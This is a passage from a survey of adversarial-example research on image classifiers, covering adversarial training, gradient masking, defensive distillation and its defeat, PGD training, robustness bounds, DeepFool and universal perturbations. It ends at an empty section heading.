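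Kurakin and colleagues found that training on the least-likely-class attack, which had seemed to work, failed against attacks that take many small steps. The table gives accuracy on ImageNet with changes of up to 16 brightness levels.

| Attack | Ordinary network | Adversarially trained network |
|---|---|---|
| None | 78.4% | 77.6% |
| One step towards the least likely class | 29.5% | 73.9% |
| Many steps towards the least likely class | 0.7% | 1.5% |
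| Many steps away from the true class | 25.9% | 23.2% |

Training on the many-step examples themselves brought no robustness and cost accuracy on clean photographs. They suspected that their networks were too small.

Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, found out what one-step training had done. A network can achieve a low loss on one-step examples in two ways. It can become robust, so that no small perturbation does much damage. Or it can change its own gradient so that the attack goes the wrong way:

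$$\text{loss}(x_{\text{FGSM}}) \ll \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \text{loss}(x + \delta).$$

Damaging perturbations then still exist, but the gradient at the image no longer leads to them. This is gradient masking.

The second outcome occurred in the ImageNet network. Tramèr and colleagues compared the perturbations from one-step and many-step attacks, which should point in similar directions if the loss is close to linear. The average cosine between them was 0.13 for ordinary Inception v3 and 0.02 for the adversarially trained version. The adversarially trained network's loss curved sharply close to each image. It had not become flat, since its average gradient length was 0.17, compared with 0.10 for the ordinary network.

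Cheap attacks could get round this. All of those below stay within 16 brightness levels, and the network's error on clean photographs was 22.0%.

| Attack on the adversarially trained network | Error |
|---|---|
| One step along its own gradient | 26.6% |
| One step along the gradient of another network, Inception v4 | 36.3% |
| Two steps along its own gradient | 58.3% |
| A random step, then one along its own gradient | 64.8% |

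A random first step was more useful to the attacker than a first step along the network's own gradient.

This counts against the claim that networks are vulnerable because they are too linear. One-step training produced a network that was less linear around its images and still easy to fool, so adversarial examples do not require a nearly linear loss right around the image. A defender of the claim could reply that the curvature is confined to the immediate neighbourhood of each image. The gradient becomes useful again after a random step, so the loss may still be roughly linear over longer distances. But the cosine is already low for the ordinary network, at 0.13. Near-linearity seems to be a better explanation of why a single step is often enough than of why adversarial examples exist.

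Tramèr and colleagues proposed adding examples made for other, fixed networks to the training data, because the network in training cannot influence those networks' gradients. This lowered the highest error that any transferred attack caused in another ImageNet network, Inception ResNet v2, from 34.5% with plain one-step training to 27.0%. White-box attacks with many steps, or with a random first step, still succeeded about as often as before.

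### Filtering the input and flattening the layers

In *Towards Deep Neural Network Architectures Robust to Adversarial Examples*, Gu and Rigazio (2014) tried to remove the perturbation before it reached the classifier. They assumed that the blind spots were small, so a little noise or blur should push an image out of them. The best blur they tried cut a small MNIST network's error on adversarial digits from 99.9% to 43.5%, but with either noise or blur the error stayed far above the 1.8% on clean digits. They concluded that the blind spots are fairly large and continuous, which counts against the pocket hypothesis and agrees with the broad regions of the linear account.

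Gu and Rigazio got far better results with an autoencoder, which they trained to turn adversarial digits back into the originals and leave clean digits unchanged. It reduced the same network's error on adversarial digits to 2.3%. It also kept errors below 10% on adversarial examples made for networks not used in its training, so the perturbations for different networks must have much in common.

The attacker can, however, treat the autoencoder and the classifier as one longer network and backpropagate through both. The combination was then easier to fool than the classifier alone, requiring an average distortion of 0.049 rather than 0.084.

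Gu and Rigazio then added a training penalty that discourages each layer's output from changing quickly with its input, an approach similar to the one recommended in the 2013 Lipschitz analysis. The penalty moved the decision boundary slightly farther from the digits, raising the distortion needed to cause a misclassification from 0.084 to 0.107, but the error on clean digits also rose, from 1.8% to 2.3%. Adding Gaussian noise to every layer during training worked nearly as well. On a slightly larger network, noise raised the distortion from 0.087 to 0.099 and the penalty raised it to 0.102, each with a clean error of 2.0%.

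### Defensive distillation

The most promising defence of the period came from Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*. Distillation was a method for compressing a large network into a small one by training the small one on the large one's confidences. The defence uses two networks of the same size and adds a temperature $T$ to the softmax:

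$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}.$$

A high temperature spreads the confidence more evenly over the classes. The defender trains the first network at a high temperature, labels the training images with that network's confidences, trains the second network on those labels at the same temperature, and uses the second network at $T = 1$. This was meant to produce a smoother function that would generalize better around the training images.

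Papernot and colleagues tested defensive distillation against a targeted attack that changes only a limited number of pixels. The attack's success rate fell from 95.89% to 0.45% on MNIST and from 87.89% to 5.11% on CIFAR-10. Distillation had shrunk the gradients that the attack relies on by a factor of up to $10^{30}$. *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* (2016) reported that the defence also stopped FGSM.

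Gradients that small were a reason to doubt the defense. In *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* (July 2016), Carlini and Wagner (2016) changed a standard attack by scaling the scores back down before the softmax and making two other minor changes. They got the label they wanted for 96.4% of MNIST images. Their longer paper of August 2016, *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, explains why the earlier attacks had failed. A network trained at $T = 100$ compensates for the division by making its scores about 100 times larger. At $T = 1$ the scores are no longer divided. For example, scores of 2, 1 and 0 become 200, 100 and 0, and the confidence in the third class drops to about $10^{-87}$, which 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero. The gradient of the confidences also rounds to zero, so the search stops. Biggio's group had found the same kind of flat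 surface in sigmoid networks in 2013.

Carlini and Wagner avoided the problem by working with the scores instead of the confidences. To reach a target class $t$, their attack keeps the perturbation small while it lowers

$$f(x') = \max\Big(\max_{i \ne t} z_i - z_t,\; -\kappa\Big),$$

where the $z_i$ are now the scores for the altered image $x'$. This quantity falls as the target's score catches up with the highest of the others, and it stops falling once the target leads by $\kappa$. The attack succeeded on every image, with or without distillation. For random target classes, distillation raised the average L2 norm of the perturbation only from 1.76 to 2.2 on MNIST and from 0.33 to 0.60 on CIFAR-10. Raising the temperature from 1 to 100 had cut the old attack's success rate on MNIST from 91% to 0.5%, but it had no effect on how far away the nearest adversarial examples were.

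Examples made for an undefended network also fooled the distilled one every time when $\kappa$ was about 40, a setting that makes the undefended network very confident in the wrong answer. Carlini and Wagner recommended that anyone proposing a defence test it against both a strong direct attack and high-confidence examples transferred from an undefended network. FGSM still failed against distilled networks even with the scores scaled back, and they could not explain why.

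They also suggest that the failure of distillation is less surprising if the linear explanation is right, because reducing overfitting would not then remove the cause of adversarial examples. This is weak support for the linear explanation. Distillation hardly moved the decision boundaries, so its failure is compatible with any explanation of why they lie so close to the images.

### Training against the strongest attack

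Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, began with the guarantee they wanted and worked back to a training method. They combined the attacker's problem and the defender's into one:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \max_{\delta \in \Delta} \; \text{loss}(\theta, x + \delta, y) \Big].$$

The inner maximum is the worst loss that any permitted perturbation $\delta$ can cause on an image. Training adjusts the weights $\theta$ to minimize the average of this loss over the data. If this loss is close to zero for an image, no permitted attack on that image works, known or unknown. FGSM training is a special case that replaces the inner maximum with a linear estimate.

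For the inner problem they used projected gradient descent, or PGD. It starts from a random point within the permitted distance of the original image, takes a small step in the direction of the gradient's signs, moves any pixel that exceeds the limit back to it, and repeats. Apart from the random start, this is the basic iterative method of 2016. Each training step updates the weights on the resulting examples as if they were ordinary data. Danskin's theorem justifies this for smooth functions and exact maxima. Networks of rectified linear units satisfy neither condition, but the loss still fell steadily.

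The loss can have many local maxima, so PGD could in principle miss the worst perturbation. Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images. The runs ended at many different points with very similar losses. The directions from the image to these points were typically at right angles to one another. Mądry and colleagues conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. Some of the damaging perturbations had a negative dot product with the gradient at the image, so they would have lowered the loss if it were linear over that distance.

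| Attack | Accuracy on MNIST, $\varepsilon = 0.3$ | Accuracy on CIFAR-10, $\varepsilon = 8/255$ |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.8% | 87.3% |
| FGSM | 95.6% | 56.1% |
| Strongest PGD attack tried | 89.3% | 45.8% |

The MNIST result is less impressive than it looks. Almost every pixel is close to black or white, so rounding each one to the nearer of the two removes most changes of 0.3. Tramèr and colleagues point out that this rounding gives similar robustness without adversarial training. CIFAR-10 has no such shortcut, and adversarial training also lowered accuracy on its clean images from the 95.2% that the same architecture reached with ordinary training.

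Network size mattered a great deal in PGD training. Small networks trained this way gave every image the same label, although they could learn to classify clean images well. A decision boundary that stays some distance from every training image has to be more complicated than one that only separates them. This fits Kurakin and colleagues' suspicion that their ImageNet networks were too small for many-step training.

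Mądry and colleagues also found that a network trained on one-step FGSM examples with a large $\varepsilon$ overfitted to them and had no resistance to PGD. Training on FGSM examples was reasonable when $\varepsilon$ was small, because the loss was then often close enough to linear for FGSM to find nearly the same examples as PGD.

### Robust accuracy today

Attacks continued to develop after PGD, and the usual test is now AutoAttack, a set of four attacks that needs no manual tuning. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) describes it as the standard tool of RobustBench, the reference leaderboard for robust classifiers. According to *VanillaBench* (2026), the leaderboard covers 98 robust models from 2018 to 2024 for CIFAR-10 at $\varepsilon = 8/255$, the limit that Mądry and colleagues used.

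*Auto-ART* (2026) used ten of these models, whose robust accuracies range from 43.21% to 70.69%. The best dates from 2023, and the leaderboard's record may be higher. That model still misclassifies nearly three images in ten under changes of at most 8 brightness levels out of 255, although the task has only ten classes.

Much of the gain since 2017 must come from more than plain PGD training. In *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025), a small network trained that way on CIFAR-10 scored 46.95% under AutoAttack at the smallest of four perturbation sizes and 11.48% at the largest. The paper also shows that one-step training still fails when the perturbations are large. On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, a one-step method that starts from random noise nearly matched PGD training at the smallest size, with 22.68% against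 23.78%. At the largest size, PGD training scored 4.13% and the one-step method scored zero.

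## 2015 to 2016: the distance from an image to the decision boundary

Defensive distillation defeated one attack and failed against a slightly different one, so an attack's success rate is an unreliable measure of robustness. The distance from an image to the nearest decision boundary does not depend on which attack is used. In *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations*, Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard (2015) defined robustness as this distance and proved limits on it that hold for every training method.

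They studied classifiers with two classes, which label an image by the sign of a score $f(x)$. The smallest perturbation that changes the label has length

$$\Delta_{\text{adv}}(x) = \min_r \|r\|_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x)\,f(x+r) \le 0,$$

and the classifier's adversarial robustness, $\rho_{\text{adv}}$, is the average of this length over all images. The true labels play no part in it. Robustness to random noise is the average length that random perturbations can have before more than a small share of them, 1% in the experiments, change the label.

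### Vertical and horizontal lines

The paper illustrates these definitions with the task of telling vertical lines from horizontal ones. Each picture is a square of $d$ pixels containing one line of brightness 1 on a background of 0. Brightness also gives a faint clue to the line's direction, because a small constant $a$ is added to every pixel of a picture with a vertical line and subtracted from every pixel of a picture with a horizontal line.

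A linear classifier can ignore the lines and use only the total brightness:

$$f_{\text{lin}}(x) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{d}} \sum_i x_i - 1.$$

The line contributes $\sqrt{d}$ to the sum and the clue contributes $da$ or $-da$, so the score is $\sqrt{d}\,a$ for every vertical picture and $-\sqrt{d}\,a$ for every horizontal one, and the classifier never makes a mistake. Its weight vector has length 1, so the size of the score is the distance to the boundary. For pictures of 5 by 5 pixels with $a = 0.02$, that distance is 0.1. An attacker can cover that distance by darkening every pixel of a vertical picture by 0.02, about five of 256 brightness levels. The distance between a vertical picture and a horizontal one is about 2.8.

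A quadratic classifier can use the direction of the line instead. For pictures of 2 by 2 pixels, with $x_1$ and $x_2$ in the left column and $x_3$ and $x_4$ in the right, the paper gives

$$f_{\text{quad}}(x) = x_1x_2 + x_3x_4 - x_1x_3 - x_2x_4,$$

which factors into $(x_1 - x_4)(x_2 - x_3)$. Each bracket compares two diagonally opposite pixels, so a constant added to the whole picture cancels out. The score is 1 for vertical lines and −1 for horizontal ones. To bring it to zero, an attacker has to make one of the two differences vanish, and the cheapest way is to move two opposite pixels halfway towards each other. This takes a perturbation of length $\sqrt{1/4 + 1/4} = 1/\sqrt{2}$, or about 0.71, whatever the value of $a$. The result no longer looks like a vertical line. With $a = 0.05$, the linear classifier's distance for pictures of this size is only 0.1.

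Both classifiers have zero error, so they score the same on a test set. Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard call orientation a stronger "concept" than brightness, and propose measuring a concept's strength by robustness. Later work on non-robust features developed the same idea that a cue can be accurate but fragile.

### A ceiling on robustness

No linear classifier without errors can do better than $f_{\text{lin}}$ on this task. This follows from a general theorem. If the two classes are equally common and the score has no constant term, every linear classifier satisfies

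$$\rho_{\text{adv}} \le \tfrac{1}{2}\,\|\mu_1 - \mu_{-1}\|_2 + 2MR,$$

where $\mu_1$ and $\mu_{-1}$ are the average images of the two classes, $R$ is the error rate and $M$ is the greatest length that an image can have as a vector.

The proof is short. The distance from $x$ to a flat boundary is $|w \cdot x| / \|w\|$. If the classifier is always right, $|w \cdot x|$ equals $w \cdot x$ in one class and $-w \cdot x$ in the other, so the average distance is

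$$\frac{w \cdot (\mu_1 - \mu_{-1})}{2\|w\|} \le \tfrac{1}{2}\,\|\mu_1 - \mu_{-1}\|_2,$$

because a dot product cannot exceed the product of the two lengths. For an image on the wrong side, this calculation counts the distance as negative. Correcting the sign adds at most $2M$ for each such image, and a share $R$ of the images need the correction.

In the line example, the class averages differ by $2a$ at every pixel, which gives a ceiling of exactly $\sqrt{d}\,a$. Photographs present the same difficulty because objects appear in many positions, sizes and poses, so the average picture of one class looks much like the average of another. An accurate linear classifier for such a task must have its boundary close to the images, however it was trained.

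For quadratic classifiers, the upper limit on robustness depends on the averages of products of two pixels, which can differ between classes even when the average images are the same. Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard concluded that adversarial examples are caused by "low flexibility", meaning that the classifier is too simple for the difficulty of the task. They presented this as an alternative to the 2013 suspicion that neural networks are too nonlinear. *Fundamental limits on adversarial robustness* (2015), a workshop version of the paper, describes the results as going "in the same direction" as the linear explanation. The two accounts still differ, because the flexibility account allows that a linear classifier may be flexible enough to be both accurate and robust on an easy task, where the class averages are far apart.

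The theorems compare upper bounds on robustness, and a high upper bound doesn't guarantee that a classifier is robust. In the journal version, *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2017), Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard warn that a given quadratic classifier need not be more robust than a given linear one. They add that engineers seldom apply linear classifiers directly to pixels, and that a bound on distances between extracted features is hard to convert into a bound on distances between images.

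### Digits and photographs

The experiments used two tasks, telling handwritten 4s from 5s and telling airplanes from automobiles in CIFAR-10. The researchers scaled every image to length 1 and measured the average distance from a training image to the nearest training image of the other class, which was 0.72 for the digits and 0.39 for the photographs. They assumed that a perturbation a tenth of that distance would not change what the image shows.

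| Classifier | Digits: test error | Digits: adversarial | Digits: noise | Photos: test error | Photos: adversarial | Photos: noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear SVM | 7.0% | 0.08 | 0.97 | 21.3% | 0.04 | 0.94 |
| Quadratic SVM | 1% | 0.19 | 2.15 | 15.3% | 0.03 | 0.73 |
| Cubic SVM | 0.6% | 0.24 | 2.51 | 15% | 0.04 | 0.89 |
| RBF SVM, wide | 1.1% | 0.16 | – | 16% | 0.04 | – |
| RBF SVM, narrow | 0.5% | 0.32 | – | 13.1% | 0.06 | – |

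SVM stands for support vector machine. An RBF classifier is more flexible when its units are narrower. The noise columns omit the RBF classifiers because they often assign a few small regions to one class and all the remaining space to the other, so no amount of noise reliably changes the label.

On the digits, the more flexible classifiers are more robust, as the theory suggests, but they are also more accurate. On the photographs the pattern almost disappears, and the cubic classifier is no more robust than the linear one. Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard suggest that this task needs an even more flexible classifier or a better training method. Because either could explain a failure to find the pattern, it is hard to see what result would count against the hypothesis.

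Most of the theorem's upper bounds are too high to constrain the distance. For a quadratic classifier without errors, they are 1.4 for the digits and 0.87 for the photographs, both more than the typical distance between the classes. For a linear classifier without errors, they are much lower, at 0.14 and 0.06. But the linear classifier got 14.5% of its training photographs wrong, and the error term raises its bound to at least 0.35. The theorem therefore doesn't explain why the measured distance was only 0.04.

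Tests on convolutional networks gave mixed support to the idea that more flexible classifiers are more robust. Among networks with one, two and three hidden layers, all with an error of about 35% on CIFAR-10, robustness rose clearly from one layer to two but hardly at all from two to three. Making a one-layer network wider had almost no effect. Perturbations with a norm about 0.3% of the image's fooled both VGG-16 and VGG-19, which are much deeper. These networks are far more flexible than a cubic classifier, so flexibility alone is evidently not enough. It may still be necessary, since in the later experiments with PGD training, small networks failed to learn and larger ones succeeded.

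The choice of the L2 norm was also disputed. In a 2015 lecture, Goodfellow had argued for the max norm because an L2 limit of 3.96 allows a handwritten 3 to become a 7, while a max-norm limit of 0.14 prevents it, even though changing all 784 pixels by 0.14 gives the same L2 length. Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard replied that the comparison was unfair because the L2 limit allows vastly more images. A max-norm limit allowing an equal volume of images would be about twice as large, at 0.3. They agreed that the max norm probably suits MNIST, but gave an example with pale grey sports balls for which the L2 norm works better.

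### Why random noise does so little

In the table, the linear classifier tolerates a random noise vector about 12 times as long as the adversarial perturbation on digits and about 24 times as long on photographs. The number of dimensions explains both ratios.

A random perturbation of length $\eta$ has components along $d$ perpendicular axes, one of which points straight at the boundary. The squares of the components add up to $\eta^2$. Since every direction is equally likely, each square is $\eta^2/d$ on average, and the perturbation typically moves the image towards or away from the boundary by only $\eta/\sqrt{d}$. A random perturbation must therefore have a length of about $\sqrt{d}\,\Delta$ to reach a boundary at distance $\Delta$.

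The 1% threshold allows a more exact prediction. In many dimensions the component is close to normally distributed, and a normal variable exceeds 2.33 standard deviations 1% of the time, so the ratio should be $\sqrt{d}/2.33$. This is 12 for the 784 pixels of a digit and 24 for the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 photograph. The quadratic and cubic classifiers have similar ratios, even though their boundaries are curved.

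In *Robustness of classifiers*, Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016) extended the result to curved boundaries and to "semi-random noise", in which the attacker looks for the best perturbation within a randomly chosen subspace of $m$ dimensions. Projecting the direction of the boundary onto such a subspace leaves about $\sqrt{m/d}$ of its length, so the perturbation has to be about $\sqrt{d/m}$ times as long as one chosen freely. Setting $m = 1$ gives pure noise, and $m = d$ gives the ordinary attack. A subspace with only 1% of the dimensions makes the perturbation just ten times as long, which on ImageNet may still be too small to notice. In one demonstration, the perturbation could only combine faint copies of the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016", yet an invisible combination made a network label the picture "pineapple".

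The proof holds for a curved boundary only if the boundary curves gently relative to its distance from the image. The researchers measure curvature by the radius of the largest ball that fits against the boundary at its tightest point. With 1% of the dimensions, this radius must be at least 500 times the distance from the image to the boundary.

They then compared the formula with measured distances for four networks, two on small images and two on ImageNet. They used 1,000 images per network and subspaces with as few as 1% of the dimensions. The measured distance averaged 1.00 to 1.10 times the predicted one. This is strong evidence against the pocket hypothesis. If the nearest errors lay in small pockets, most random subspaces would miss them, and the attacker would have to go much further than the formula predicts.

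This is weaker evidence that the boundaries are flat everywhere. The researchers looked at two-dimensional slices rather than computing the curvature, and saw sharp bends only where the boundaries of different classes meet. For the proof to cover pure noise on ImageNet, the radius of curvature would have to be more than 750,000 times the distance to the boundary.

Later measurements broadly agree with these results. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019) uses the relation in reverse, predicting the distance to the nearest error from a model's error rate in Gaussian noise. If a linear model gets 1% of noisy copies wrong when the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, its nearest error is at a distance of about 0.23. For most test points in the paper's experiments, the measured distance was close to the one predicted this way. In *The geometry of neural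 network decision boundaries* (2026), the distance to the boundary grows smoothly from one axis to the next, starting from the nearest boundary point, and it grows mostly in the first few dimensions.

Because the $\sqrt{d}$ result only relates two distances, it explains why a network can resist noise even when its decision boundary is close, but not why the boundary is close.

### DeepFool

The existing attacks were poorly suited to measuring these distances because the L-BFGS search of 2013 was slow and FGSM usually went well past the boundary. *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) introduced a faster method. It treats the network as linear, moves the image to where the boundary would then be, and re-estimates the boundary from there.

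With two classes, the nearest point on a flat boundary has an exact formula, and each step is

$$r = -\frac{f(x)}{\|\nabla f(x)\|_2^2}\,\nabla f(x).$$

With more classes, the algorithm repeats these steps:

1. For every other class $k$, compute how far its score is behind that of the original class, and call the gap $g_k$. Compute also the difference $w_k$ between the gradients of the two scores.
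2. Estimate the distance to the boundary with class $k$ as $g_k / \|w_k\|_2$, and choose the class for which it is smallest.
3. Move the image by $g_k w_k / \|w_k\|_2^2$, which would land exactly on that boundary if the network were linear.
4. Stop if the label has changed. Otherwise start again from the new image.

After the last round, the researchers lengthen the total perturbation by 2% to make sure it crosses the boundary. DeepFool usually needed fewer than three rounds. Like the L-BFGS search, it gives only an upper limit on the true distance.

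The table gives the average length of the perturbation as a percentage of the length of the image.

| Network | Data | DeepFool | L-BFGS | FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet | MNIST | 20% | 25% | 100% |
| Fully connected | MNIST | 11% | 12% | 39% |
| Network in Network | CIFAR-10 | 2.3% | 2.4% | 12% |
| LeNet | CIFAR-10 | 3.0% | 3.9% | 13% |
| CaffeNet | ImageNet | 0.27% | – | 3.5% |
| GoogLeNet | ImageNet | 0.19% | – | 4.7% |

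DeepFool took about a tenth of a second to perturb an MNIST digit on LeNet, while L-BFGS took more than four seconds. The gap in perturbation size between DeepFool and FGSM is partly due to the test. FGSM is designed for the max norm, and the researchers gave it one step size per network, large enough to fool 90% of the images, while DeepFool fits the size of the perturbation to each image. When they measured both in the max norm, FGSM's perturbations were only about two to three times as large.

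Perturbations that are too large can also make adversarial training less effective. Moosavi-Dezfooli and his colleagues gave trained networks five more passes through the training set, using only altered images. DeepFool examples made the MNIST networks about 50% more robust and Network in Network about 40% more robust. FGSM examples sometimes made networks less robust, and they raised LeNet's error on clean digits from 1% to 4.4%. The researchers suspected that FGSM's large changes can turn one digit into another, so that the network learns from wrong labels. Doubling or tripling the length of DeepFool's perturbations also reduced the gain in robustness. These results need not contradict the gains from FGSM training in 2014, because the training loss then also included the clean digits.

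### One perturbation for most images

All these attacks compute a new perturbation for each image, but *Universal adversarial perturbations* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2016) showed that a single perturbation can change a network's label for most photographs. The paper's algorithm starts with a perturbation $v$ of zero and goes through a set of training images. When adding $v$ to an image doesn't change its label, the algorithm uses DeepFool to find the smallest extra change that would, adds this to $v$, and shrinks the result back to the permitted size. It repeats the pass until $v$ changes the labels of enough of the images.

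The researchers used 10,000 training images and allowed a change of at most 10 brightness levels out of 255 in any value. They tested the perturbations on 50,000 other ImageNet photographs:

| Network | Labels changed by its own perturbation | Labels changed by VGG-19's perturbation |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-F | 93.7% | 64.0% |
| CaffeNet | 93.3% | 57.2% |
| ResNet-152 | 84.0% | 58.0% |
| GoogLeNet | 78.9% | 53.6% |
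| VGG-16 | 78.3% | 73.5% |
| VGG-19 | 77.8% | 77.8% |

These figures count every changed label, including labels that were already wrong, and CaffeNet misclassifies 42.6% of unaltered photographs. A perturbation computed from 500 training images, fewer than one per class, changed more than 30% of GoogLeNet's labels on new photographs. The networks assigned most altered images to a few "dominant" classes, which the researchers guessed take up large regions of the input space.

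Retraining gave limited protection. After five passes in which half of the training images carried one of ten universal perturbations, a newly computed perturbation still changed VGG-F's label for 76.2% of images. After a second round of retraining, the rate was 80.0%.

The proposed reason is that the boundaries near different images face in similar directions. If their directions were unrelated, a universal perturbation would work no better than random noise, which by the $\sqrt{d}$ rule would need an L2 norm of about 20,000 on this scale. A universal perturbation with a norm of 2,000 changed 85% of CaffeNet's labels, while random noise of the same norm changed 10%.

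To test the idea, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues collected the shortest adversarial perturbation for each of many images, which is perpendicular to the decision boundary at the point where it reaches it. Most of these perturbations lay close to a subspace with far fewer dimensions than the images. A random perturbation from the 100 most important dimensions of this subspace changed 38% of the labels on new images, nearly four times the rate for ordinary noise but less than half the rate for the universal perturbation. Shared directions therefore seem to explain part of the universal perturbation's effect.

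Flat decision boundaries cannot easily explain all of a network's vulnerability to universal perturbations, which are single perturbations that fool it on many images. With a linear classifier and two equally common classes, adding one fixed vector moves one class towards the boundary and the other away from it, so it can fool the classifier on at most half of the images. In *Analysis of universal adversarial perturbations* (2017), Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues proved that small universal perturbations exist for flat boundaries if the directions perpendicular to them span few dimensions. They found that in deep networks these directions span too many dimensions for the proof to explain why the observed perturbations are so small. They attributed the remaining vulnerability to curvature. The boundary bends towards the image in certain directions, so a perturbation in one of those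 directions reaches it sooner, and many images share these directions. *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?* (2018) confirms that the directions are largely shared.

This seems to contradict the 2016 finding that boundaries behave as if they were flat. Both can be true if the boundary curves strongly in only a few directions, because a random subspace would overlap little with them. The formula for semi-random noise would then hold under weaker conditions than its proof assumes.

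The boundary's curvature helps explain why one perturbation works on so many images, but *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020) cautions that a curved boundary is not necessarily easier to attack than a flat one. How easily a classifier can be fooled on an image depends on the image's distance from the boundary, whatever the boundary's shape.

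## 2015 to 2016: objections to the linear explanation and the tilted boundary

The linear explanation soon became the usual account of adversarial examples. Between October 2015 and August 2016, several groups published results that did not fit it well. Some only wanted to amend it, but Thomas Tanay and Lewis Griffin, at University College London, rejected it. They proposed that adversarial examples occur when the decision boundary tilts until it lies close to the data.

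### Adding noise to adversarial images

Tabacof and Valle (2015), in *Exploring the Space of Adversarial Images*, tested whether adversarial images are isolated points or fill broad regions. They attacked logistic regression and a convolutional network on MNIST, and OverFeat, a deep network trained on ImageNet. For each classifier they made 125 adversarial images with a search similar to the one used in 2013, added random noise to each image 100 times, and recorded the classifier's labels.

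Most adversarial images were not isolated. Moving all of them out of the wrong class took noise much stronger than the distortion that had put them there. The original images were even more stable. One would expect this near a flat boundary, because the search for an adversarial image stops just past the boundary, while the original image lies further from it.

The test rules out pockets that are small in every direction, but not regions that are thin in only a few directions. OverFeat has 146,523 input values, so by the $\sqrt{d}$ rule random noise moves an image along any one direction by only about 1/380 of the noise's length. With OverFeat, either nearly all of the 100 noisy copies kept their label or nearly all changed it. A flat boundary does not explain this, because noise should push at most about half of the copies back across it. The boundary therefore probably curves around some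 of these images.

Tabacof and Valle also doubted that linearity was the cause, because logistic regression seemed no easier to fool than the convolutional network. They call logistic regression more robust in their summary, but their measurements don't support this. The distortions that fooled it had an average standard deviation of 18 brightness levels, against 23 for the network, with a wide spread in both cases. They also confuse how linear a classifier is with how steeply its output changes with the input.

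### Copying another image's representation

Sabour, Cao and colleagues (2015), in *Adversarial Manipulation of Deep Representations*, attacked the inside of the network instead of its answer. They took a source image $x$ and an unrelated guide image $g$, and looked for a slightly altered source $x'$ whose activations in some layer match the guide's:

$$\min_{x'} \; \|\phi(x') - \phi(g)\|_2^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \max_i |x'_i - x_i| < \varepsilon,$$

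where $\phi$ is the list of activations in the chosen layer. They usually set $\varepsilon$ to 10 of 255 brightness levels, and people could see no trace of the guide in the result.

In CaffeNet's last hidden layer, which has 4,096 units, the attack reduced the distance between source and guide to an average of 12% of its original value. For 100 random pairs, the network gave the altered image the guide's label 95% of the time and never the source's. In 71% of cases, the altered image and the guide had the same three nearest neighbours in that layer. The ordinary adversarial examples that Sabour and colleagues made for comparison did not have representations that resembled those of natural images in this way.

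To test the linear explanation, they replaced the network with its first-order approximation around the source,

$$\phi(x') \approx \phi(x) + J(x' - x),$$

where the matrix $J$ holds the derivative of every activation with respect to every pixel. They found the best perturbation for this linear version and gave the result to the real network. The distance to the guide never fell below 80% of its original value, so linearity does not account for these images.

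This doesn't refute the linear account of ordinary adversarial examples. An attacker who wants a wrong label has to change the order of a few scores, and a rough linear approximation may be enough for that. Matching 4,096 activations at once is much harder. Sabour and colleagues claimed only that linearity was not an obvious explanation for their new kind of image.

They also ran the attack on untrained networks with random weights. The distance again fell to 12% with one kind of random weights, and to 26% with another, so the effect may come from the architecture. However, the attack often failed on handwritten digits and low-resolution pictures unless the changes were large enough to show traces of the guide.

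### Linear, but only near the object

If a network were a linear classifier, its response to an altered image, $f(x + \eta)$, would be the sum of its responses to the image and to the perturbation, $f(x) + f(\eta)$. Luo, Boix and colleagues (2015), in *Foveation-based Mechanisms Alleviate Adversarial Examples*, tested this on three ImageNet networks and found $f(\eta)$ "completely unrelated" to the change caused by adding $\eta$ to a photograph. Close to the photograph, though, the score changed roughly linearly.

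The position of the perturbation mattered as well. When Luo and colleagues kept only the part that covered the object, accuracy fell almost as much as with the whole perturbation. When they kept only the part that covered the background, accuracy was about 40 percentage points higher. In a linear classifier, a change anywhere in the picture could affect the score. They therefore proposed that networks respond linearly only to small changes, and only where they recognize an object. Rectified linear units make this plausible, because a unit at zero can stay there when its input changes slightly.

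This corrects a strong reading of the 2014 paper, which had claimed only that networks are close to linear around an image. The test for local linearity also slightly favors a linear result. Luo and colleagues drew a straight line between the score of the photograph and the score at twice the adversarial perturbation, then measured how far the scores in between strayed from it. A line that meets the curve at both ends will usually fit fairly well in the middle. The score can fall almost steadily overall even if its slope keeps changing, which may reconcile this result with Sotoudeh and Thakur's later finding that the gradient at an image is a poor guide even a short distance away.

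The amended account led Luo's group to propose cropping the picture as a defence. They called this foveation, after the fovea, the part of the retina with the sharpest vision. Networks learn to recognize objects at many positions and sizes, so they should still recognize the object after cropping. But they are not trained to respond consistently to a perturbation that has moved, so cropping should disrupt the attack. The table gives top-5 accuracy, which counts an answer as right if the true label is among the network's five best guesses. The attack used is the 2013 search for the smallest perturbation.

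| Network | Clean | Attacked | Attacked, then cropped by hand-drawn boxes | Attacked, then cropped automatically |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 78.4% | 0.5% | 78.0% | 70.8% |
| GoogLeNet | 87.4% | 1.0% | 83.1% | 78.8% |
| VGG | 85.4% | 0.6% | 82.6% | 81.6% |

The smallest perturbations move an image just past the boundary, so almost any disturbance can undo them. Perturbations about five times as large fooled the networks despite the crop. An attacker who knew which crop the defender would use could also design a perturbation for it, reducing accuracy to between 1.8% and 3.1%. A different crop restored accuracy to 77–83%, but the attacker in these tests prepared for only one crop at a time.

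### Does the number of pixels matter?

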